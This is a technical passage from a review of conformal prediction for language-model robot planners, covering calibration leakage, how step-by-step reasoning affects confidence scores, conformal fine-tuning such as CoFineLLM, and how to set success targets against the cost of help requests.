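Suppose the threshold is the 44th-lowest of 400 true-option scores, which is KnowNo's choice for an 85% target. That score might be 0.30 if retrieval excludes each task's own entry, and 0.60 if it includes it. New tasks don't have entries of their own, so if a quarter of their true options score below 0.60, a planner with the higher threshold covers only 75% of them instead of 85%. Including the tasks' own entries would therefore lower the success rate. It would also lower the help rate, because at most one option can score 0.60 or more.

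The leak would be weaker for ambiguous tasks, because the knowledge base stores all the valid options without recording which one the user wants. A task's own entry would reveal that both sodas are acceptable, but not that this user meant the Pepsi.

The published success rates show no sign of a large leak. On both kitchen datasets, introspective planning succeeded at least as often as KnowNo, which can't have a leak because it retrieves nothing. A smaller leak would be hard to detect, because with 200 test tasks, chance can easily shift a success rate by two or three points, and the random draw of calibration data adds further variation.

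R2-VLA avoids the problem by keeping its calibration tasks separate from its retrieval data. Introspective planning could do the same with modest drawbacks, since 200 entries were enough for good results with GPT-3.5. The other 200 labelled tasks could then be used for calibration. KnowNo's safety margin would be a little stricter with fewer cases, because the threshold would be the 19th-lowest of 200 scores (9.5% of the way up the list) instead of the 44th-lowest of 400 (11%).

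Alternatively, the planner could use all 400 tasks for both retrieval and calibration, but skip each task's own entry during calibration. This would remove the copied answers without setting aside any labeled tasks. The usual proof would no longer apply exactly, because calibration tasks would retrieve from 399 entries and new tasks from 400, and the calibration tasks would also serve as examples for one another.

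## What step-by-step reasoning does to confidence scores

When a model explains its reasoning before scoring, as in introspective planning, the explanation becomes part of the text from which it computes the probability of each answer letter. If the explanation ends with "so the robot should do C", the letter C gets nearly all the probability. The score then mostly reflects how well the letter matches the explanation, and gives little indication of whether a second explanation of the same task would also have ended at C. Reasoning can therefore make confidence scores less reliable even when it makes the planner right more often.

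### Letter probabilities before and after reasoning

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured how step-by-step reasoning changes confidence on MMLU, a test with more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Seven models answered every question twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose with reasoning. The average probability of the chosen letter also rose for all seven models, and it rose more when that letter was wrong.

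The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between the probability of the chosen letter and the share of those choices that were right.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same answer both ways, direct | Same answer both ways, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
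| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The last two columns are more informative because they cover only questions on which a model picked the same letter both times, so its accuracy is identical and only the probability has changed. On these questions, the error grew for all seven models. On the full test, it shrank for the two OpenAI models, probably because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to offset the extra confidence. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained specifically to reason.

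The probability after reasoning still carries some information. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave its letter a probability of 0.94, compared with more than 0.99 after correct reasoning. *PiCSAR* (2025) uses this probability to choose between several reasoning chains (written-out lines of reasoning), and the probability often determines the choice when the chains look equally plausible. For a robot, though, a wrong letter at 0.94 leaves at most 0.06 for the right one. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude both, leaving the prediction set empty, and the robot would ask for help without a menu of options.

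### One wrong chain against ten chains

Suppose D is the right option and the planner samples ten reasoning chains for the same task. Seven end at B, two at D and one at A. After each chain, the option it ended at gets a confidence score of 0.98 and the other four get 0.005 each.

| Option | Score after one chain that ends at B | Average score over the ten chains | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
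| A | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| D (right) | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

The average gives the right option a score forty times higher than the single wrong chain does. In symbols, a single chain r gives p(y | x, r), the probability of option y given the task x and that particular chain. Averaging estimates

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r),

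where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. This is the model's probability of ending at y when nobody knows in advance which chain it will write.

Suppose that 60 of 400 calibration tasks are like this one, and that in the other 340 every chain ends at the right option. With an 85% target and KnowNo's safety margin, the threshold is the 44th-lowest score given to a right option. A planner that uses one chain per task gives the right option 0.005 in about 48 of the 60 hard tasks, so its threshold is 0.005. With the averaged scores, the threshold is 0.20. The table also shows results for 50 hard tasks instead of 60, assuming new tasks come in the same mix.

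| Hard tasks in 400 | Score | Threshold | Help rate (per task) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One chain | 0.98 | 0% | 90% |
| 50 | Average of ten | 0.20 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 60 | One chain | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | Average of ten | 0.20 | 15% | 100% |

With 50 hard tasks, the single-chain planner beats its target without ever asking for help. Scores near 0 and 1 are harmless, and even convenient, as long as wrong chains are rarer than the error allowance. But with ten more hard tasks, the planner always asks for help, while the help rate with averaged scores rises by only 2.5 points.

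The example assumes exactly two right votes in every hard task. If each chain has a 20% chance of ending at the right option, all ten miss it in about 11% of hard tasks, or six or seven of the 60, which is far too few to cause a collapse. Three chains would all miss it in about 31 of the 60. That is fewer than 44, so three chains would be enough at an 85% target. At 95%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score even before any margin, and three chains would be too few, so a stricter target needs more chains as well as more questions.

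Averaging helps only if the chains differ. Liang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick the most probable token, so ten runs would mostly repeat one chain. Even at higher temperatures, the answers may agree. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested a rule that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, using three small language models in six configurations. A vote over ten sampled answers was often unanimous. Tasks with unanimous votes all get the same estimated chance of being safe to carry out, and if that estimate is too low for the rule, the robot carries out none of them. In two of the six configurations, a rule based on the vote alone never let the robot carry out a clear instruction. Derner avoided this by combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. In a conformal planner, a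 unanimous wrong vote would do as much harm as a single wrong chain.

### What each reading costs

The call counts below exclude the call that writes the five options. A "reading" is a short call that returns the letter probabilities after a chain of reasoning. Some interfaces return these probabilities at the end of the chain, so they don't need a separate call.

| Where the score comes from | Calls per decision | Calls to calibrate on 400 tasks | Needs token probabilities |
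|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, before reasoning | 1 | 400 | Yes |
| Letter, after one chain | 1 chain + 1 reading | 800 | Yes |
| Letter, averaged over ten chains | 10 chains + 10 readings | 8,000 | Yes |
| Share of votes in ten chains | 10 chains | 4,000 | No |
| Confidence stated after one chain | 1 chain | 400 | No |

Reasoning chains are also much longer than single-letter answers. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo generated 35,000 tokens at a total cost of $4.80, while Retrieval-Q-CoT without conformal prediction generated 81,000 at a total cost of $8.90. If the difference is mostly reasoning, nine more chains per task would add over 400,000 tokens.

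Two methods get part of the benefit with less computation. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) measures the probability of each option after every sentence of the first chain, and a small decision model uses the changes in these probabilities to determine whether more chains are needed. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) keeps at most ten important tokens from the reasoning and averages over likely alternatives to them instead of over whole new chains. A conformal planner could use either method if it treats calibration tasks and new tasks the same way.

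A planner could also score the chain itself by the model's certainty about each token. One such measure averages this certainty over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 chains from a small reasoning model on mathematics problems and found that this minimum keeps falling as a chain gets longer. The measure would therefore penalise long reasoning, much as raw sentence scores penalise long options. It also gives only one number per chain, while the conformal rule needs one per option.

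### Retrieval-Q-CoT under conformal prediction

The closest published test on robot tasks is Liang and colleagues' comparison from 2024. They applied conformal prediction to Retrieval-Q-CoT, the baseline that retrieves reasoning the model wrote without human labels, and calibrated it on the same 400 tasks as KnowNo and introspective planning. On Safe Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4 Turbo, it had a lower threshold and larger prediction sets than introspective planning, and it asked needless questions much more often at every target. On ambiguous tasks it overstepped less at first, but its overstepping fell little as the target rose, while that of introspective planning fell clearly. (Liang and colleagues published these results as charts, without the underlying figures.)

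The explanations alone can't account for the needless questions, which appeared once the planner used scores and a threshold. When the model instead listed the options it considered valid, Retrieval-Q-CoT asked about only 2.6% of the unambiguous tasks and succeeded in 88.0% of all tasks, which is close to what an 85% conformal target would give.

Scores near 0 and 1 would produce both patterns. A few confidently wrong chains lower the threshold, which lets in irrelevant options on clear tasks. When the chain settles on one meaning of an ambiguous task, the other meaning scores too low to pass even a much lower threshold, so the robot keeps guessing. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they credit introspective planning with better reasoning about ambiguity. The two explanations are compatible, because although introspective planning also takes its scores after a single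 chain, its labelled examples probably make wrong chains rarer. In the example above, the single-chain planner had problems only when wrong chains outnumbered the error allowance.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make scores less extreme. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that grades other models' answers. When the prompt asked for an analysis before the grade, the share of grades with a probability above 0.99 fell from 51.4% to 25.6%, and the conformal intervals became tighter, possibly because an analysis can discuss an answer's merits without naming a grade. A robot builder could try the same approach by asking the planner to comment on each option, without stating a conclusion, before it gives the letter of its choice.

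### Confidence that reasoning models state

Many companies now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a planner can't access such a model's token probabilities, it can use the confidence the model states instead, but studies of stated confidence seem to conflict.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's confidence scores were better on every measure. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.042 for a reasoning model built on the same base, although their accuracy was almost equal.

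Discrimination improved less reliably. For the same pair, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. In all three exceptions among the 36 comparisons, the ordinary model discriminated better, and all three were on multiple-choice questions, the format KnowNo uses. Yoon and colleagues explain that the ordinary models tended to state 95% when their own answer was on the list and 85% when they had to choose the nearest option, and call this an unearned advantage. A conformal rule would still benefit from it, because the rule depends only on the order of the scores.

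The two properties diverged even more in another of their experiments, which removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from one model's reasoning before it produced a confidence score. On TriviaQA, the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but discrimination improved from 0.782 to 0.837. Removing the passages where the model explored alternatives and backtracked made both worse. A builder who picks a reasoning style for its low calibration error could therefore pick the one that causes more help requests.

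Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more pessimistic results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and became more overconfident when allowed to reason for longer. Having a model look for flaws in the first chain of reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

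Much of the conflict comes from what each study compares. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, and a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be overconfident; theirs rarely stated confidence below 55%. They also found that calibration improved as a chain of reasoning unfolded, but that forcing a model to continue past the chain's natural end didn't necessarily help. Their results fit those of Fu and colleagues better than the titles suggest. On one factual dataset, ordinary models were best calibrated with no reasoning, and they improved only when the prompt included examples of a reasoning model exploring and correcting itself.

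Newer models still differ in how useful their confidence scores are. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit patient records and state their confidence in each verdict, then calculated how many verdicts a clinician would have to review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

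None of these three studies used conformal sets or robots. They measured confidence only in the answer the model chose, but a planner also needs a confidence score for the runner-up. With only ten confidence bands, many options would also get the same score.

### Questions that have no single answer

A robot must also recognise when an instruction doesn't determine an action. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability in 20 models, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. A model passes if it expresses uncertainty, points out what is missing or declines to answer.

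Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. In one of them, raising the limit on reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem can't be solved.

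This is a reason for a planner not to rely on a letter read after the final answer, since the doubt may have disappeared by then. Prompt instructions can help: Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing when a model should abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model without much needless abstention. KnowNo's task is also easier in one respect, because its list already contains the competing actions and the option "not listed here". The abstention experiments involved neither robots nor conformal sets, and their models date from early 2025 or before. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies repeats Liang and colleagues' conformal comparison on a newer model, so a builder has to measure the effect of reasoning directly.

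### Testing a planner with and without reasoning

The test needs labelled tasks that the planner doesn't use as retrieved examples.

1. Split the tasks into a calibration set and a held-out set.
2. Have the model write the options once per task, and keep the same list in the same order for both versions.
3. Score every task without reasoning and again with it. Record the true-option score, the runner-up score and the top score.
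4. Compute a separate threshold for each version from its own calibration scores, at the target the robot will actually use.
5. On the held-out tasks, count the true-option scores that reach the threshold (coverage), the runner-up scores that reach it (requests with a menu) and the top scores that fall short (requests from empty sets).

The target in step 4 can change which scores work better. If reasoning leaves 8% of the true-option scores near zero, the threshold stays high at a target of 85% but falls to near zero at 95%. Scores read without reasoning might decline more gradually, which would make them better at 95% even if they were worse at 85%.

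Both versions run on the same tasks, so the builder can compare them task by task. If reasoning removes 28 help requests on the held-out tasks and adds 12, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The builder should repeat the test with other splits of the tasks and check how many of the 28 instructions were ambiguous, because reasoning that settles on one meaning of an ambiguous instruction removes the request by guessing.

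## Fine-tuning the model to produce smaller sets

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task. This could raise the threshold and lower the runner-up scores together. Unlike retrieved examples and step-by-step reasoning, it adds no text for the model to read before it scores the options. However, the early attempts on robot planners went badly.

Ren and colleagues tried fine-tuning GPT-3 in 2023, when it was the most powerful model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Even with thousands of examples and several different settings, the model answered the multiple-choice questions with very low accuracy and always overfitted, meaning that it learned its training examples without getting better at new ones.

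In 2024, Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on simulated tasks but excluded some kinds of ambiguous wording from the training data. Help rates rose by 14% on average, largely because the model did worse on the excluded wording. Fine-tuning the option scoring cut help rates by less than 5% on average, and requests again rose on the excluded wording. GPT-4 without fine-tuning did better at most success rates, and Mullen and Manocha concluded that a builder should prefer the newest model to a fine-tuned older one.

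### Putting the threshold into the training loss

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score the model gives to the right action. A score of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.60, and a score of 0.90 gives 0.11. This loss does not depend on the threshold, so it gives no special reward for lowering a wrong action's score from just above the threshold to just below it, even though that can make a help request unnecessary.

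Some researchers had already trained classifiers with the conformal step in mind. Colombo and Vovk (2020), in *Training conformal predictors*, chose a model of handwritten digits by minimising the p-values of the wrong labels. Their model had only one adjustable number, so they could search through its values. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, introduced conformal training, or ConfTr, for neural networks. It splits each batch of training examples in half, computes a temporary threshold from one half and forms prediction sets for the other, and training favours smaller sets. ConfTr replaces the sharp cut-off between options in the set and options outside it with a smooth curve that gives each option a degree of membership between 0 and 1. On five image datasets, the best version of ConfTr cut the average set size under the threshold rule by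 1.8% to 18.5%.

CoFineLLM, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2025, brings the idea to a language model that plans for a robot. (These are Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, not the Wang, Sun and Dobriban who designed the singleton-optimised rule.) They presented it at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference in June 2026. The loss for each training example is

cross-entropy + λ × [p_max − δ]₊,

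where p_max is the score of the strongest wrong action, δ is the current threshold and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The brackets with the plus sign mean "or zero, if the difference is negative". The penalty applies only when the right action's own score reaches δ. With δ = 0.30, four cases cover the possibilities:

| Right action | Strongest rival | Prediction set | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
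| 0.55 | 0.35 | Both | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | Right action only | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.40 | Both | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | Rival only | 0 |

In the first case the robot would ask for help, and the penalty disappears once the rival action falls below 0.30. In the last case the robot would carry out the wrong action without asking, yet the penalty is zero, so only the cross-entropy loss trains the model. Wang and colleagues designed the penalty this way so that training concentrates on finding the right action while the model is wrong, and on shrinking the set once it contains the right action.

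Using only the strongest rival fits the robot's rule of asking for help whenever the set contains more than one option. ConfTr's size term adds up the membership of every option, so it also rewards cutting a set from four options to three, even though the robot would still have to ask.

Training changes the scores, so the threshold δ has to change too. CoFineLLM recomputes δ every ten epochs (rounds of training) from a separate set of calibration missions, using the lowest right-action score in each mission, as KnowNo does. Between updates δ is constant, so the penalty pushes the scores of rival actions down towards it, while cross-entropy has to raise δ by improving the lowest right-action scores.

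### The grid-world test

Wang and colleagues tested CoFineLLM in BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid world containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent moves within a 6 × 6 area and has six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. At every step the model receives the mission, its earlier actions and a list of what is nearby, such as "a yellow ball 1 step left". Some missions only require going to an object, while the longest require picking one up and placing it next to another.

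The planner was Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model with about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they introduced harder missions gradually. They sampled 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for validation. The target success rate was 95%, λ was 0.1, and each figure is an average over three runs.

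| Model | Mean set size | Help rate (per step) | Missions finished without help | Missions with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.000 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 1.138 | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| CoFineLLM | 1.109 | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was confident in a wrong action on every validation question. Its threshold fell so low that every set included all six actions, and the person would have had to choose the agent's action at every step.

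Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the help rate by 87.3 percentage points, and the conformal penalty lowered it by another 3.0. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from teaching it the task. The penalty still eliminated almost a quarter of the remaining requests, and it let the agent finish about 34 more of the 400 missions without asking for help.

### Why ConfTr learned nothing

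Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a version of the ConfTr loss, but its help rate stayed at 100%, with all six actions in every set. They explain that the model was confidently wrong at the start, and that the ConfTr loss barely changes when scores are that close to 0 or 1.

Training adjusts a model according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the model changes. Suppose the model gives the right action a probability of 0.001. If the action's raw score, before conversion to a probability, rises by a small amount, the probability rises by only about a thousandth of that amount, but the logarithm of the probability rises by almost the full amount. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm, so its gradient is large when the model is most wrong. The ConfTr loss in this experiment used the probabilities themselves, so its gradient was close to zero in those cases.

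CoFineLLM's penalty has the same weakness because it also depends on probabilities, but CoFineLLM avoids the problem by including a cross-entropy term in its loss. Wang and colleagues don't report results for ConfTr with cross-entropy added to its loss, or for ConfTr started from the model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning. Either would have made the comparison informative.

The ConfTr baseline also differed from the original method. Stutz and colleagues found it difficult to train on probabilities, probably because of limited gradients, and switched to log-probabilities. Their method also accounts for how each change to the model would move the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues used the same fixed δ between updates for the baseline as for their own method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this particular loss fails on a confidently wrong model, but weak evidence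 against ConfTr as Stutz and colleagues used it.

### How far to trust the three points

At λ = 0.1 the penalty is very weak. In the case with scores of 0.55 and 0.35, cross-entropy contributes 0.60 to the loss and the penalty contributes 0.005. The gradients are a fairer comparison. For the rival's raw number, cross-entropy gives a gradient of 0.35, and the penalty adds 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.023, which is under 7% more. By the same formula, the penalty never adds more than 10% at this λ. Small pushes in the same direction can add up over many training steps, but it would help to know how much the results vary without any penalty.

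Wang and colleagues don't report the spread of their three runs. A gap of 8.6 points in missions finished without help would be unusual if only the choice of 400 missions varied, but training runs and thresholds also vary. With 400 calibration missions and a 95% target, the threshold depends on roughly the 20th-worst mission, and a few unlucky steps can move it.

Results with other penalty weights are somewhat reassuring:

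| λ | Help rate (per step) | Missions finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy only) | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 46.2% |

All three penalty weights beat the baseline, so CoFineLLM's result is less likely to be luck. But the comparisons share one baseline, and if its runs happened to be poor, every weight would look good. The gain shrinks as the penalty grows. A heavy penalty may interfere with learning the task, or the differences between the weights may be noise.

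Both fine-tuned models also succeeded more often than they needed to. At a 95% target, about 20 of the 400 missions should fail, and only about 5 did. Without tied scores, average coverage should be at most about 95.25%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for an overshoot this large. One possibility is that many missions have several correct routes. If the labelled action is "turn left" but turning right also works, a set that contains only "turn right" misses the label and the mission still succeeds. Whatever the cause, the comparison between the two models is fair, since both reached 98.7%. But the robot was asking for more help than a 95% success rate required, and the penalty might be worth more or less at a threshold that really gave 95%. (CoFineLLM also asked for less help than ordinary fine-tuning at the other targets its developers tried.)

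### Requests that training should leave alone

These missions specify the agent's task fairly exactly. In one, the agent must go to "a red ball" when there are several, but any of them would presumably do. The agent's questions are about which way to turn, which a better planner would not need to ask. In a kitchen, some help requests come from ambiguous instructions like "Put the Coke in the drawer", where the robot should ask which drawer.

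When an instruction could mean either of two drawers, CoFineLLM's penalty counts the drawer the user didn't mean as a wrong action. If half the users mean the top drawer and half the middle one, and the threshold δ is 0.30, a model that gives 0.5 to each drawer correctly asks every time, but its penalty is 0.2 on every example. A model that gives 0.71 to the top drawer and 0.29 to the middle one never asks, and its penalty is zero. This is because the middle drawer is below the threshold, which leaves nothing to penalize when the user means the top drawer, and the penalty doesn't apply when the right action is itself below the threshold, as it is when the user means the middle drawer.

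The honest model has a lower average cross-entropy loss than the guessing model, 0.69 against 0.79. At λ = 0.1 this difference easily outweighs the penalty. At λ = 0.5 the combined loss is slightly lower for the guessing model, at 0.790 against 0.793. Training might never reach the guessing model, because the average penalty stays at 0.2 until the middle drawer's score drops below the threshold, and a constant penalty provides no gradient. This applies to the hard cut-off in the published settings. The paper also describes a smoothed version, which would provide a gradient towards guessing.

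A builder could keep the planner asking for help when it needs to by not applying the set-size penalty to ambiguous examples. Someone would have to label those examples, and the training would have to include them, or the model may lose its ability to recognise them. Measuring the help rate separately on clear and ambiguous instructions would show whether the fine-tuned planner had stopped asking necessary questions.

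### A smaller world with different objects

Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on 80 missions in a 3 × 5 grid containing traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, keeping the threshold from the original world. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CoFineLLM reduced the per-step help rate from 11.7% to 6.0%. It also increased the share of missions finished without help from 58.9% to 71.7% and the share of correct plans from 95.1% to 98.1%. A TurtleBot with an added arm then carried out some of the plans in a model town, such as putting a fire hydrant next to a red car.

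Both models met the 95% target, although the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to missions from a new source. The 12.8-point difference is only about ten missions, so it supports the main result but isn't conclusive.

The new world is also easier in one way, since it has 15 cells instead of 36. Only the layout and objects changed, and the missions are of the same four kinds as before. Mullen and Manocha's fine-tuned models failed on unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity, which this test does not include. Wang and colleagues also did not compare their billion-parameter planner with a larger model that had no fine-tuning, so they did not test Mullen and Manocha's advice to use the newest model instead of fine-tuning.

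Labelling the training data also takes time. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step tasks. At that rate, labelling 4,000 training missions would take about 40 hours, unless a simulator can supply the right actions.

### Other training methods from 2026

Newer work on conformal training mostly concerns tasks other than robot planning. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes training a classifier with a penalty on prediction sets above a chosen size, which for a robot would be one. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) applies conformal training to the factuality of a language model's reasoning.

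ConfTr's size penalty can give some classes more weight than others, an option worth testing on robots. Stutz and colleagues used it to cut the average set size for many individual image classes by 20% or more, though the average over all classes usually rose slightly. A robot builder could use such weights to reduce questions about fetching drinks while accepting more questions about the microwave.

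Other 2026 systems reduce help requests without training the planner to produce smaller sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* has its model list the user's possible hidden intentions, such as the left or right hole for a block, and give each a probability. It then judges the robot's actions in light of each intention. This lowered the help rate while keeping coverage high. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* explains that R2-VLA judges thresholds on complete runs because one uncertain movement can affect everything that follows. CoFineLLM's penalty, by contrast, weights every step equally, although only a mission's worst step counts towards the threshold.

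Nobody appears to have repeated the CoFineLLM experiment on a larger or newer model.

### Calibrating last, on fresh missions

After fine-tuning, the planner needs a final threshold calibrated on missions that were not used in training. A model gives higher scores to correct actions it has already seen, so calibrating on the training missions would set the threshold too high, as would letting introspective planning retrieve a calibration task's own entry. The planner would then ask for less help but could miss its target.

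Stutz and colleagues discard the thresholds from training and compute a new one from held-out data. The separation between training and calibration data is less clear in CoFineLLM. The model never trains on the answers to its 400 calibration missions, but those answers determine δ, which determines which training examples receive a penalty. This influence is indirect and probably small, and coverage of 98.7% gives no sign of harm. The influence grows if the builder also uses those missions to choose λ or to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues note that the calibration missions used in training need not be the ones used afterwards, but they describe only three sets of missions, with no fourth for the final threshold. At Ren and colleagues' rate, labelling a fourth set of 400 would take another four hours.

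The builder should also calibrate the model in exactly the form the robot will use. Small fine-tuned models often run on limited hardware, and builders commonly quantise them, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets at different quantisation levels and temperatures. Changing these settings after calibration altered the scores enough to break the assumptions behind the guarantee, even when the tasks stayed the same. If a planner is fine-tuned at full precision and then quantised, the builder should therefore compute its threshold after quantising it.

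## Setting the success target against the burden on people

Once the model is fixed and calibrated, the user still has to choose ε, the share of tasks the robot may get wrong. A smaller ε means more help requests, so the right choice depends on how much the extra success is worth to the person who answers them.

### One planner at four targets

Wang and colleagues trained CoFineLLM, the fine-tuned grid-world planner, for a 95% success target and published results at that target and, without retraining, at 85%, 90% and 96%. The share of missions with at least one help request is 100% minus the share finished without help.

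| Target | Help rate (per step) | Missions with a request | Missions with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 29.7% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 50.2% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 61.7% | 99.0% |

Success is above the target in every row. The gap is largest at 85%, where the target allowed failure in 15% of missions and the agent failed in only 3%. A user who wanted 95% success and set the target to 95% would have received help requests in half of all missions. Setting it to 85% would have given 97% success in these tests, with requests in about one mission in thirteen.

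The help rate is measured per step and the success rate per mission, so dividing one by the other mixes units. The next table shows that ratio and one that measures both rates per mission.

| Change of target | Extra success (points) | Extra help per step, for each point of success | Extra missions with a request, for each failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 90% | 0.6 | 5.7 points | 37 |
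| 90% to 95% | 1.1 | 4.8 points | 19 |
| 95% to 96% | 0.3 | 12.0 points | 38 |

The individual ratios are unreliable, because 0.3 points is about one mission in 400. Over the whole range from 85% to 96%, success rises by 2.0 points and the share of missions with a help request rises by 53.9 points, so the agent asks for help in about 27 more missions for each failure it prevents.

The benefit of better confidence scores also depends on the success target. At an 85% target, training with CoFineLLM's conformal penalty cut the share of missions with a help request to 7.8%, from 23.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. At 96%, it cut the share only from 62.2% to 61.7%. Builders should therefore compare models at the target the robot will use.

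### A price for requests and a price for failures

One way to choose is to put a cost on each kind of event and pick the target that minimises

cost of a request × help rate + cost of a failure × failure rate.

The help rate and the failure rate must cover the same unit, such as a mission. Only the ratio of their weights affects the choice of target, so an interrupted mission can have a weight of 1. If a failed mission has a weight of 30, CoFineLLM's 85% target, with 7.8 interrupted and 3.0 failed missions per 100, gives a weighted total of 7.8 + 30 × 3.0 = 97.8.

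| Target | Failure costs 10 times an interruption | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 37.8 | 97.8 | 307.8 |
| 90% | 53.7 | 101.7 | 269.7 |
| 95% | 63.2 | 89.2 | 180.2 |
| 96% | 71.7 | 91.7 | 161.7 |

With these figures, the 85% target is best up to a ratio of about 25, 95% is best between 25 and 38, and 96% is best above that. The 90% target is never best, though a few different outcomes among the 400 missions could change this.

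Suppose a failed mission takes ten minutes to fix. If a person takes one minute to answer a help request, including the time to return to what they were doing, the ratio of fixing time to answering time is 10 and the user should choose a success target of 85%. If the person is already watching the robot and answers in ten seconds, the ratio is 60 and a target of 96% is better. The same robot can therefore need different targets in different households.

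The published experiments didn't measure how much of a burden requests place on people. Ren and colleagues counted requests and options, CoFineLLM was tested mostly in simulation, and R2-VLA's robot sent its requests to another trained model. A builder would have to time real people answering requests. Each request may also become more of a burden as the number grows, since a tenth question in an hour is probably more annoying than the first, and a person who tires of the questions may stop using the robot.

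Failures also differ in severity. When the person halts a task, they are interrupted and the work is left undone, while a wrong action can ruin a microwave. The cost rule can weight each kind of failure separately, but a single ε can't, because it limits only their total.

### Comparing the requests with random ones

Any robot that hands enough decisions to a person will succeed often, so a high success rate doesn't show that it asked about the right tasks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* tests for this with R2-VLA, its system for deciding when a robot should request an expert's movement. With one model, R2-VLA asked at 49.0% of decision points and succeeded in 72.0% of tasks. A robot that asked equally often but at random moments succeeded in 65.5%, and one that never asked succeeded in 62.8%. Choosing when to ask therefore accounted for 6.5 of the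 9.2 percentage points that R2-VLA gained over never asking.

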